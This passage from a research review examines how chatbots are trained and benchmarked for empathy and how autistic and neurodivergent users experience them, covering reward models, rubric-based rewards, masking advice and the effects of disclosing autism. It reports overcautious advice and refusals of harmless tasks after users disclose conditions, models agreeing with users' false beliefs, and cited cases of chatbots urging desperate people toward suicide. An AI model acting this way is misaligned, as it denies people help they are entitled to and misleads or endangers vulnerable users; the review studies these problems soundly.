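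One of their reward models combined participants' ratings with terms based on the Bradley-Terry formula. These terms always ranked the rewritten empathic version above the original, and the original above the unempathic version. Because no rater made these choices, the reward model learned the researchers' definition of empathy from them, although the participants' ratings also influenced its scores.

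GPT-4o wrote opening questions for additional training conversations, with instructions to imagine people of different sexes, ages, occupations and family roles. The instructions didn't mention neurotype or communication style. Another language model wrote the simulated users' later messages.

The adapters reduced the gap between desired and perceived empathy by 73%, according to the researchers' own metrics and reward models. They also maintained the intended pattern better than written instructions did as conversations grew longer. But because the adapters respond to the task rather than the person, two people in the same distressing situation would get the same adapter, even if one wanted comfort and the other wanted a plan. Shayegani and colleagues had the data to look for such differences, because participants had stated how much empathy they wanted before each conversation. However,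 a level of empathy is less informative than a style, since a person can want a lot of understanding and very little sympathy.

### A rubric that changes with each turn

Later work tries to account for changes during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, introduces CARE, in which a language model writes a new rubric before each of the chatbot's replies. The rubric divides a total weight of 1 among cognitive, affective and proactive empathy and lists criteria for each. A second model scores the reply on those criteria, and the weighted average of the scores is the reward.

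For a user with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond, CARE's rubric gave proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. For a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, it gave affective empathy the 0.45 weight. CARE can thus reward practical help when a message shows a need for it. But it infers that need from the conversation, so someone who wants a plan but describes only their distress will probably get the default.

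That default comes from two sources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first wrote about 1,500 example rubrics from existing support conversations. The rubric-writing model then learned from 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people, with the majority deciding which was better. Voting of this kind can exaggerate a majority preference before any training starts. In the invented example with a pooled rate of 0.74, the warm reply would win a vote of three random raters 83% of the time:

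0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

An ordinary reward model trained on the results of those votes would learn a gap of +1.60. That is larger than the +1.39 it would learn from the majority's individual choices, even though the minority also voted.

CARE uses the choices somewhat differently, but they still changed its priorities. Before the model learned from the choices, its rubrics gave cognitive empathy the most weight throughout a conversation. Afterwards, affective empathy had the most weight until about the eighth turn. This is the clearest sign in any of these projects that pooled human preferences move a reward towards comforting people first.

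Another part of the training may have contributed by encouraging the rubric to give most weight to whichever kind of empathy appeared most often in the preferred reply. Seven of the 15 support strategies on the researchers' list counted as affective, and a reply that used several of them could make affective empathy look like the priority.

The researchers compared CARE with RLVER and their own reproduction of MICA, starting each from the same small Qwen model. The table gives each method's EMPA scores from three different judges. Higher scores are better.

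| Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| RLVER | 26 | 15 | 19 |
| MICA | 52 | 28 | 25 |
| CARE added to RLVER | 96 | 84 | 38 |

CARE came first with every judge, as it did on EQ-Bench 3, but its lead was far smaller when GPT-5.5 was the judge. RLVER, which had helped so much with its own simulated users, was no better than the untrained model according to two of the three judges. Learning to please one simulated user evidently doesn't guarantee pleasing another, which is a reason to doubt that any of these scores would carry over to real people whom the simulations don't represent.

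In a blind test, 15 people with backgrounds in psychology chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time when they had a clear preference, and MICA's and RLVER's about 24% each. CARE won clearly, but almost half of the choices went to the other replies, and a system that learns only from the winner discards whatever those replies had in common.

CARE's results also suggest that rewarding empathy doesn't always make chatbots more soothing. On EQ-Bench 3, all three judges gave CARE higher overall scores than MICA but lower warmth scores. CARE's replies asked more questions and more often offered information or a new way of looking at the problem. The researchers warn that models and annotators may still reproduce "cultural assumptions about appropriate support", but they don't extend the warning to neurotype.

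### What nobody has measured

None of the papers on these methods reports a reward model's scores separately for autistic and non-autistic raters, so the claim that reward models impose a neurotypical style is an inference from how developers build them. The mathematics shows that pooling can override a minority with consistent preferences, much as consensus scoring does in a benchmark, but whether autistic people are such a minority depends on what users want.

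Researchers could test this directly with an existing reward model, without training a new chatbot. They could ask autistic and non-autistic people to choose between replies to their own messages, then compare how often the model gives the chosen reply the higher score in each group.

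## What neurodivergent users report

Autistic people who write online about chatbots mostly describe benefits, and many like the patience and kindness that empathy benchmarks reward. They complain more often about losing their own voice than about getting too much sympathy. Most of this evidence comes from social media posts and one small experiment, so it shows what some users experience but not how common each experience is.

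### What people use chatbots for

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, which left 3,984. One researcher then led the coding of first-person accounts and labelled 239 excerpts as benefits and 50 as risks.

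The most common benefit, described in 86 excerpts, was translation between autistic and non-autistic communication. Users asked ChatGPT to soften blunt emails or look for hidden meanings in messages they received. Another 58 excerpts were about starting tasks and organising thoughts, 50 were about users recognising or understanding their own autism, and 45 were about emotional support.

Excerpts about benefits outnumber those about risks by almost five to one, but the ratio doesn't measure how much good or harm chatbots do. An excerpt about a tidier email counts as much as one about losing the ability to write emails unaided, and people who gave up on ChatGPT early may never have posted about it. Ma and colleagues could not verify that the posters were autistic or had written their posts without AI. They think their sample leans towards people who are verbally fluent and comfortable with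 technology.

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, compared discussions of AI in Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. They found 61 communities for neurodivergent people, but only 27 had enough discussion of AI to analyse. From these they coded 1,653 posts, comments and replies written between November 2022 and January 2024. The table shows the share of each group's coded entries that described each use of AI.

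| Use | Autism | Social anxiety | ADHD | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with other people | 35% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 34% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Learning | 7% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 6% | 26% | 14% |

People with ADHD mostly wanted help summarising documents and deciding what to do first. One shared a prompt for an ADHD coach that would start with the easiest tasks to build momentum. Dyslexic users mainly complained about having to read the replies, and some wanted to speak and listen instead. How a chatbot expresses sympathy therefore probably matters more to autistic and socially anxious users than to most of the others, though one person with ADHD said that venting to ChatGPT helped when they felt rejected.

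### Literal, patient and hard to offend

One user in Ma's study was overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words to ChatGPT and got help. Another liked not having to mask, because ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Some recognised their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal, logical replies, and one called it "the first place that thinks in a way we do". In Carik's study, an autistic user was relieved that ChatGPT didn't misunderstand direct questions and was moved by its kindness.

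These accounts suggest that chatbots don't simply exclude autistic people. They are compatible with Haroon and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o was judging other people's conversations in that study, whereas these users asked chatbots for help. A chatbot that would criticise a blunt remark between friends can still answer a blunt question patiently.

Users also often compared ChatGPT with people who had let them down. One person with ADHD said that three therapists had made them feel like a "broken alien", and that ChatGPT was much better than a bad therapist. So the chatbot was better than what that person had before, but they might have liked a different style even more.

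### An experiment with autistic workers

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot's advice with a person's. Eleven autistic adults, nine of them women, asked two "chatbots" about their own communication difficulties at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student who had asked a specialist how best to support a neurodivergent colleague. Each participant talked to each one twice, for up to ten minutes at a time.

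Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. On a seven-point scale, they gave GPT-4 an average of 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.20 and 4.75 for the student. GPT-4's answers were longer and faster at first, so the researchers brought them closer to the student's in length and speed for the last five participants, who still rated GPT-4 higher.

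*NeuroBridge* (2025) cites this study as showing that autistic people prefer language models to "human colleagues". But the experiment is weak evidence that autistic people prefer chatbots to people, because the student was a stranger pretending to be a machine, and a trusted colleague who knew the workplace might have done better. The experiment also used the GPT-4 of 2023, which is long out of date. It is still good evidence that a chatbot can be welcome.

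Nine participants praised the layout of GPT-4's answers, such as its numbered lists. Four liked its conversational tone, and some mentioned phrases such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!", which one might expect people who value directness to find pointless. One participant called it "awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot".

The student often asked follow-up questions before giving advice, while GPT-4 tended to guess the context and answer immediately. Seven participants found the extra exchanges off-putting. Four worried about GPT-4's assumptions, including two of those seven. In Carik's study, an autistic user rewrote a popular life-coach prompt because their mind went blank when asked questions.

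Even autistic people who consider clarifying questions polite may not enjoy answering them, particularly when they want advice quickly. A chatbot that learned to ask more questions because schemes such as EPITOME reward them might serve some autistic users worse, though nobody has tested this.

### Unwanted reassurance

There is very little evidence that autistic users dislike reassuring replies. None of these three studies lists unwanted reassurance among its main findings. An anonymous blog post, *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation*, argues that human raters' votes train models to be agreeable and socially conventional, and that the models then leave out the detail neurodivergent people want. The post's argument is close to the one about reward models, but it is one person's view. Three of Jang's participants sometimes found GPT-4's longer answers overwhelming,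 though two of them said they still preferred to have the detail.

Carik and colleagues' often-cited study found that some neurodivergent users consider chatbots' replies too neurotypical. Such complaints made up about 1.3% of the autism entries and 1.7% of the ADHD entries, a handful of posts in each group, and there were almost none in the social anxiety and dyslexia groups. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* nonetheless says that users "frequently" face this problem.

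A user with ADHD said that ChatGPT didn't capture their thought process and that they had to refine its answers many times. An autistic user resented its stock warnings about discussing autism in negative terms. Both are real problems, but neither is about sympathy, so a less soothing chatbot wouldn't solve them.

The lack of complaints is not good evidence that autistic people want reassurance, because none of these researchers asked about reassurance directly. Someone who finds "I'm so sorry" empty may skip to the next sentence without complaining. Also, most of the posts in Carik's study are from ChatGPT's first year.

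Ma and colleagues found that users were more concerned about ChatGPT agreeing with them than about it comforting them. They labelled 18 excerpts as "reinforcing delusional thinking", meaning that ChatGPT had accepted ideas it should have questioned. That label is stronger than the quoted posts support, since they mostly warn people not to diagnose themselves with ChatGPT. One poster said they had convinced ChatGPT that it was autistic. Agreeing with a false belief is a different fault from offering too much sympathy, though a model trained to please people could easily have both.

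### Misread feelings

Few users in these studies complained that a chatbot had misread their feelings. The closest complaints concerned facts about the person. Besides the four participants who distrusted GPT-4's assumptions, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some autistic people said a model jumped to wrong conclusions about them. Zhang's bachelor's thesis (2025) compared language models' narratives of ADHD experiences with first-person accounts and found recurring distortions, but this is not evidence of how models interpret people who have ADHD.

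Users' reports are a poor way to detect this problem. Someone with alexithymia may be unsure what they feel and accept a chatbot's wrong guess, so researchers need to measure the chatbot's accuracy separately.

### Advice to mask

The evidence on masking advice is better, because Jang and colleagues could read what GPT-4 had told people. It sometimes recommended keeping eye contact, smiling or joining large group discussions. It still did this, though less often, when participants had said they were autistic. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) describes someone who asked how to make friends, and the chatbot suggested walking up to people and talking to them.

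A job coach who specialises in neurodivergent clients reviewed the conversations. She often found the advice similar to her own, but thought that "be approachable" would mean little to someone who doesn't already know how non-autistic people show that they are approachable. She also objected when GPT-4 told a participant to embrace their unique qualities, because many people she works with have got into trouble for being themselves.

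Her two objections conflict, because advice to conform can encourage masking, while advice to be oneself can lead to someone losing their job if their manager is intolerant. A useful answer depends on the workplace, which GPT-4 seldom asked about and some participants didn't want to explain. The participants, however, valued GPT-4's help in working out unwritten non-autistic rules.

There is direct evidence that one 2023 model, GPT-4, gave advice that would require masking. But the study had 11 participants and one reviewer, and it didn't track whether anyone took the advice or what happened if they did. The advice also may not have come from training for empathy, since GPT-4 could have learned it from ordinary career guides.

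### The user's words in another style

All three studies contain evidence that chatbots replaced autistic people's wording with a more conventional style, usually because the user asked. In Carik's study, about 14% of the autism entries described using a chatbot to get the tone or intention of a message right, and about 3% complained that the chatbot's writing lacked their personal voice. One of Ma's users wanted to tell a colleague that three messages had produced only vague promises while customers grew furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead.

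That user seems to have been pleased, and the note may well have worked better than the original. Another user said they had ChatGPT edit their messages "to sound less like an AI". Chambers and Kelley found only a slightly higher rate of false AI detections for posts from autistic forums, but a person accused even once of sounding like an AI may not want to risk it again.

Some people came to find the habit a burden. One user who came to rely on ChatGPT for every email said it felt like "the ultimate masking", because algorithms were dealing with other people through the user. Ma and colleagues coded 16 excerpts as describing this kind of loss, compared with the 86 about translation. Two of Jang's participants were reluctant to use GPT-4 in conflicts at work because they wanted to speak in their own voice.

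The pressure comes partly from readers who take directness as rudeness, and the chatbot makes it easier to give in to them. Ma and colleagues suggest a tool that would leave the message unchanged and add a note explaining that its directness signals honesty, not aggression. The reader would then do some of the adapting, though an employee might hesitate to send such a note to a manager.

### Masking and mental health

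Many autistic people say that masking, also called camouflaging, exhausts them. *Autistic Adults' Experiences of Camouflaging and Its Perceived Impact on Mental Health* (Bradley, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 277 autistic adults, who described both positive and negative sides of masking. According to *Applications of identity-based theories to understand the impact of stigma and camouflaging* (Rivera and Bennetto, 2023), these respondents felt that masking brought short-term gains but seriously harmed their mental health when they did it for long periods.

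*The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that people who mask more tend to have poorer mental health. Of the 24 papers that examined depression, 19 found significantly more of it among autistic people who masked more. Most of the associations were small or medium, and they were usually strongest for "assimilation", or trying to fit in socially.

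The questionnaire may explain part of that last result. Its assimilation items cover whether people feel free to be themselves and whether they avoid or force themselves into social contact. Anxious or depressed people might score high on these items even if they did little to hide their autism. Hodge and Meltzoff also report similar associations in non-autistic people, so the harm of hiding oneself may not be specific to autism.

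A correlation also can't show which came first. Masking could make people anxious, anxious people could mask more, or stigma could cause both. *Camouflaging in autism* (van der Putten, Mol and colleagues, 2025) tested the order by giving 332 autistic adults the same questionnaires about two years apart. If masking damages mental health, people who masked more at the start should have got worse compared with the others. Instead, their difficulties decreased slightly, while difficulties increased among people who masked less. Initial mental health didn't predict later changes in masking either.

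The study makes it hard to say with confidence that more masking leads to worse mental health within a couple of years, but it doesn't show that masking is good for people. Those who masked most also began with more difficulties, so some of their improvement may be extreme scores drifting back towards the average. The participants were 52 years old on average and had typically been diagnosed in their forties, so if decades of masking had harmed them, most of the harm might have happened before the study began. The second round also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how much people socialised.

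None of this research measured masking done through a chatbot, which could plausibly have either effect. Masking is tiring partly because people must constantly monitor their behaviour, and a chatbot can take over some of that monitoring in writing. But it can't remove the feeling that other people like only the edited version of them, and the user who described "the ultimate masking" felt this more strongly as the emails got easier. Other users say that talking to ChatGPT is a rest from masking. The same person could find the conversation restful and still be masking when they send someone what the chatbot wrote.

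### Opposition to chatbots in autism therapy

Some autistic people reject the use of AI chatbots in autism therapy altogether. The board of Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario) argues in *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) that AI cannot replace human connection. It says that, to save money, therapy centres now use conversational agents with children as young as three while the therapist watches from another room. It also cites cases of chatbots telling desperate people to kill themselves. The group describes its statement as the first of its kind from an autistic-led organisation and hopes others will follow.

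The statement, which cites no studies, mainly argues that "people need people". A chatbot that suited autistic communication perfectly would still be a substitute for a person, so a better empathy benchmark can't resolve this objection. Chatbots expressing empathy in a neurotypical way is not the statement's main concern, though it does mention a machine that "teaches" a child how to smile, which is close to the worry about masking.

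Some chatbot users share the concern. In Carik's study, one autistic user feared that chatbots would lead people to avoid real interaction, and another worried about giving up real friends because ChatGPT was so much easier. A third said that daily conversations with it were their only social connection and made them less lonely. Whether that person is better off depends on whether the chatbot is keeping them from friendships they would otherwise have, and we can't determine that from a Reddit post.

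The user studies also provide little information about the children A4A is most concerned about. The people posting about ChatGPT generally chose to use it and can stop, unlike a three-year-old in a therapy centre, so adults' praise for ChatGPT is no evidence that this kind of therapy is good for children.

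## What changes when a user says they are autistic

Autistic users who want a chatbot to depart from its usual style can tell it that they are autistic, which researchers call disclosure. This can help, as in the two-message dialogues described earlier, where GPT-4o faulted literal speakers less often when the prompt mentioned autism. But when users ask for advice about their own lives, the best-documented effect is that models become more cautious, and autistic people disagree about whether that is an improvement.

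### Advice to stay at home

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Caleb Wohn and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They took 12 stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted, obsessive or unemotional, and wrote a dilemma for each. In the dilemma for "introverted", colleagues invite the user for drinks after a draining day, and the user asks whether to decline and rest or go and bond with the team. Each model then wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 versions per dilemma.

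Each model had to pick one of two options and give a reason. It answered every version ten times with no information about the user and ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic". In two other conditions, the user claimed the stereotyped trait or its opposite, which showed whether the trait itself affected the advice. The four conditions produced about 345,000 responses.

Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The advice changed most in four dilemmas. The shares below combine the published counts for all six models.

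| Cautious option | No information | User is autistic | User claims the stereotyped trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% (introverted) |
| Stick with a favourite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% | 69% (obsessive) |
| Stay at home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 54% (unromantic) |
| Let an offence go instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% | 44% (dangerous) |

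Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most on invitations, where it went from recommending that users decline 16% of the time to 74%. On invitations and on trying new things, disclosing autism changed the advice more than stating the relevant trait directly. For example, users who said they were shy or antisocial were more likely to be advised to go for a drink than users who said only that they were autistic.

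Stereotypes explain only some of this. The models advised "dangerous" users to let an offence go about as often as "calm" ones (44% and 45%), so it's hard to argue that they were treating autistic users as dangerous. Wohn and colleagues suspect that the models also treat autism as a medical problem and tell users what they seem to want to hear. The advice didn't always become more timid, either. GPT-4o-mini told autistic users more often to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82% vs. 70%) and to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit (80% vs. 71%).

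In one dilemma about empathy, a classmate is afraid of failing an exam, and the user can either comfort them or help them study. When the user said they were autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended helping the classmate study 61% of the time, up from 40%, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 43% of the time, up from 31%. The other four models' recommendations barely changed. The models had no information about how this user prefers to show they care, though a particular autistic person may well prefer to give practical help.

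The forced choice probably exaggerates the effect, since a model can discuss both options in an ordinary conversation. The models tested are also well behind current ones. We can't tell whether the caution is specific to autism or would follow any mention of a health condition, because the researchers tested no other diagnosis. The effect seems to depend on the label and the setting. In a test of mental health support, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that disclosing this identity changed the framing of replies more than the recommendations.

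Advice that changes when a user mentions being autistic isn't necessarily biased. The user presumably expects the information to matter, and Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring it would be strange. For example, a tired autistic person may have better reasons than most people to turn down an invitation to drinks.

### What autistic people thought of the changes

Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States. Each saw three charts of the results and three pairs of free-form replies, one to a user who had mentioned autism and one to a user who had not. The researchers picked the examples, so the interviews show how people reacted to these replies but not how typical the replies were.

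Several participants found the replies to autistic users more specific and useful, and one dismissed the ordinary replies as fluffy. Others found the tone colder and more clinical. The paper's title comes from a man who asked whether the advice was meant for Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*. A woman who also disliked the change in tone said that "little comfort words aren't horrible". People who want concrete advice can evidently still want warmth, so a model that removes the sympathy whenever it adds detail will disappoint some of the people it is adapting to.

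Participants also disagreed about the cautious replies. When one reply discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and another thought the advice made sense. A third was glad of advice that might spare them burnout. The same person sometimes welcomed caution in one situation and found it patronising in another, so even a setting that person chose could sometimes be wrong.

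Most participants said they would still tell a chatbot they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people, and only one said they wouldn't. The two people who reacted most angrily had never used a chatbot, but both saw some value in disclosure.

Participants often judged the advice less harshly after reading the model's reasons. One had expected condescension but found concern for the user's comfort. The softening is a little worrying, because a plausible reason for one answer doesn't explain why the model gives autistic users that answer so much more often. Participants could see the pattern in the charts, but someone using a chatbot sees just one reply and its explanation.

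### A new format, the same advice about masking

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* tests newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta and Buryi built a benchmark called NDBench from 24 questions and four invented user profiles: autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. The models answered with no information about the user, with a profile, and with a profile plus four instructions, one of which was not to advise the user to mask. This produced 576 replies.

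The profile alone reduced hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" by more than 75%, from about two per reply to less than 0.5. Replies gained an average of 1.6 headings and became less cheerful in tone, although they gained about one emoji each.

Two LLM judges scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how strongly it encouraged masking. The instructions affected these scores, but the profile made almost no difference.

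| Model | No information | Profile | Profile and instructions | Change with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 | −44% |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 | −36% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the scores with instructions as 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both reductions nearly 50%. The scores were low to begin with, partly because most of the questions didn't invite advice about masking.

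Unsurprisingly, models gave less of this advice after an instruction not to give it. The more useful finding is that the profile didn't have the same effect. Besides stating the user's identity, the profile listed their traits and their preferences for communication, format, detail and tone, so the models may have cut the hedging because the profile included a preference for directness. NDBench therefore can't show how models would respond to "I'm autistic" alone.

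Less encouragement to mask isn't always better for the user. In one question, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models explained how to behave in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant, and one reply called the situation "a them problem, not a you problem". That could be a relief to hear, but it carries the risk the job coach saw in GPT-4's advice to embrace one's unique qualities.

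Gupta and Buryi tried to measure six kinds of harm or quality without human raters, but their two judges agreed well enough on only two, encouragement to mask and the quality of emotional validation. They report the agreement as 0.835 and 0.735 in the text but 0.808 and 0.700 in a table, though both pairs pass the threshold of 0.67. On infantilising, stereotyping, pathologising and refusing to help, agreement was close to zero or negative. Gupta and Buryi suggest that these faults may have been too rare in the replies for the judges to agree about them. We therefore can't tell from NDBench whether a profile makes a model more condescending, one of the main complaints in the interviews.

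Validation scores rose with the instructions, from 1.70 to 3.31 out of 4 for GPT-5. One instruction was to validate the user's experience briefly before giving advice. A prompt designed for neurodivergent users therefore includes the same convention as the empathy benchmarks, and the scoring rewards it. Nobody asked neurodivergent people whether they like this convention, though many may.

### Why a label produces a stereotype

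Autistic users who don't disclose that they are autistic get the reply that suits most people. If they do disclose it, they may get the reply the model associates with autistic people, which can be just as wrong for them.

Better knowledge of autism would not fully solve this. Suppose 10% of non-autistic people and 40% of autistic people would prefer the practical reply about the eviction to the warm one. The practical reply is then four times as likely to be the right choice for an autistic user as for a non-autistic one, but the warm reply is still the better guess for both. A model that switched to the practical reply for every autistic user would please 40% of them instead of 60%. If a model knows only that the user is autistic, it can do no better than the 60% it would get by keeping the warm reply, so the disclosure would not improve its choice.

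In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with other labels. They gave seven models details such as the age, education and occupation of 1,000 people, then compared the models' answers to 55 questions about values with those people's own answers. The details made five of the models more accurate on average. But for 55% to 83% of people, those five models' answers were closer to their group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. If another random member of the group had answered instead of the model, the figure would be about 50%.

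Replacing the list of details with a conversation reduced this effect. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 81% to 32%. But its answers were then slightly less accurate than with no information about the person, so less stereotyped answers did not fit the individual better. The study did not cover neurotype, and another model wrote the conversations, which were about careers and investments.

### What disclosure costs

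In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. Only one had selected autism or another form of neurodivergence, so the study is mainly about disability disclosure in general. An assistant doesn't ask about disability, so users have to work out in advance what might matter and type it, sometimes in every new session.

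Seven participants welcomed memory features because they saved this effort. But assistants also used stored information where it wasn't relevant. One person had mentioned that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Similarly, if a user mentioned autism while asking about office noise, an assistant could apply that remark to a question about dating months later, and the user might never know why the advice was so cautious.

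Users who tell an assistant they are autistic are also telling the company that runs it. Three participants said they told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they worried about how companies handle their data. Another had put their disability in an assistant's settings and later wondered whether this was why the company had quickly turned them down for an internship. They had no proof but could not rule it out. Disclosure can also limit what a model will do. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that mentioning a mental health condition in a user's profile can make models refuse more tasks, including harmless ones.

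Autistic people may have learned the same caution from their experiences with other people. *‘Most people have no idea what autism is’* (Edwards, Love and colleagues, 2023) analysed social media posts and found that telling others that one is autistic can help, but that poor public understanding of autism causes problems at work, in dating and in healthcare. In *From diagnosis to dialogue*, which covers older adults with a late diagnosis, one person regretted telling their employer because colleagues pigeonholed them afterwards.

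Many autistic people can't disclose a diagnosis because they don't have one. *Are items from current self-report measures adequate for assessing autistic traits* cites British estimates that about 53% of young, 89% of middle-aged and 97% of older autistic adults may be undiagnosed. Some of the ChatGPT users Ma and colleagues studied were still checking their symptoms against the diagnostic criteria. Non-autistic people who prefer plain replies also have no diagnosis to disclose.

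### Asking for a style instead

A user can avoid some of these problems by describing the reply they want, for example "be direct, skip reassurance". This doesn't reveal a diagnosis, works equally well for people who don't have one, and leaves less for the model to infer. Half of the participants in Taheri and colleagues' study did something like this, describing a need before they described a condition. One person with an anxiety disorder asked for constructive feedback without criticism. Taheri and colleagues recommend treating such a request as an access need, as important as a request for text that works with a screen reader.

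The participant who had selected neurodivergence, who was also blind and had several other conditions, made a complaint close to what critics of empathy benchmarks would expect. When an assistant apologised for a mistake, the participant responded, "I don't want your apology, I want your advice." This is only one person's reaction, and it was to an apology rather than to sympathy, but a short instruction about style could have addressed it.

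Research on personalisation offers indirect support. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measured how well the values expressed in a small model's advice matched the user's priorities. The correlation was 0.131 with no information about the user and 0.133 when the prompt included the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. It rose to 0.372 when the prompt named the priorities most relevant to the question. Human raters noticed much less difference. Their ratings for the chosen values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) also found that descriptions of people's values were more informative about their judgements than demographic details. Neither paper studied autism or how people want to be comforted.

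Several of Wohn's participants suggested describing relevant traits without mentioning autism, but that could introduce another stereotype. In Wohn and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended sending an upset friend to a therapist 65% of the time when the user claimed poor social skills, compared with 16% when the user claimed good ones. Asking for a particular kind of reply is probably safer, because the user doesn't have to describe what they can or can't do. But nobody appears to have compared the two approaches by asking autistic users to rate the results.

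A stated preference also has limits. People have to know what they want, which may be difficult for someone with alexithymia, and "skip reassurance" may be the wrong instruction on a day when they need some. Naming a diagnosis can convey more needs than anyone would want to list. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants named their muscle disease for this reason, expecting the assistant to infer that they couldn't stand. The assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

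People who like the default style never have to write these instructions. A chatbot could take on some of that work by asking whether someone wants comfort or a plan, which requires no diagnosis, but a person who can't think clearly may not welcome another question.

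## Measuring empathy by the person who receives it

A user who tells a chatbot "be direct, skip reassurance" is setting their own standard for a good reply. An evaluation can also let people set the standard by asking them to judge replies to their own messages. This avoids relying on bystanders' judgments, but the evaluation still may not work equally well for autistic and non-autistic people.

Readers often misjudge what a writer feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models labelled each post. The researchers scored these labels with F1, which combines the share of a rater's labels that were right with the share of the author's emotions that the rater caught, and has a maximum of 1. Raters who shared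 the author's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, raters who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28, and the language models averaged 0.40. Some errors were probably near misses, such as "annoyance" for "anger", but all three scores are low. Li and colleagues did not ask about neurotype.

### How AttuneBench works

For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 American adults and chatbots. Each participant first rated their mood using 20 emotion words from PANAS, a standard psychological checklist. They then received a random topic, such as debt, siblings or cooking, and discussed it with one of eight unnamed models for at least five exchanges. During the conversation, they could tag any message with an emotion from the checklist and rate the emotion's strength from 1 to 7.

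Afterwards, participants went back through the chatbot's replies and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about each, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred. The questions included whether the reply validated their feelings, whether it gave advice before asking anything, and whether it repeated emotional language so often that it felt excessive. A participant who wanted no validation could therefore say so, and a model that predicted this would score points. The chatbot then wrote a second reply based on these preferences, and the participant wrote an ideal reply and compared the three replies in pairs.

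The researchers used these records to test 11 newer models. Each model read a conversation one turn at a time and predicted the participant's emotions, their yes-or-no answers and which replies they preferred. In *HEART*, by contrast, raters chose between replies addressed to someone else.

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, predicted preferences correctly only 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Five of the 11 models tended to rank the three replies in the wrong order. Yet Opus 4.7 came last at predicting the participants' yes-or-no answers about what they had wanted, with 76.7%, while Mistral Large came first with 82.7%. A model can evidently be better than others at choosing between whole replies but worse than them at predicting what the person wanted from those replies.

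The participants never saw replies by the 11 newer models. Those models drafted replies, but an LLM judge scored the drafts, and that score doesn't count towards the overall result. AttuneBench therefore tests whether a model can predict what someone wanted, not whether that person would like what the model writes. A model might also do well partly by recognising human writing, since the participant had written one of the three replies.

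People's own answers are not perfectly stable either. Weeks after answering questions about one of their own conversations, one participant tried to predict the answers they had given. They correctly predicted 80.5% of their yes-or-no preferences but only 60% of their choices between replies. This was a single conversation, but it suggests that no model could predict people's answers with close to 100% accuracy.

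### The gap for people with a diagnosis

AttuneBench's main measure of emotion tracking compares the emotions a model predicts with those the participant tagged, and gives partial credit for emotions similar in pleasantness and arousal. The average score was 0.310 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with any diagnosis, and all 11 models did worse with the second group.

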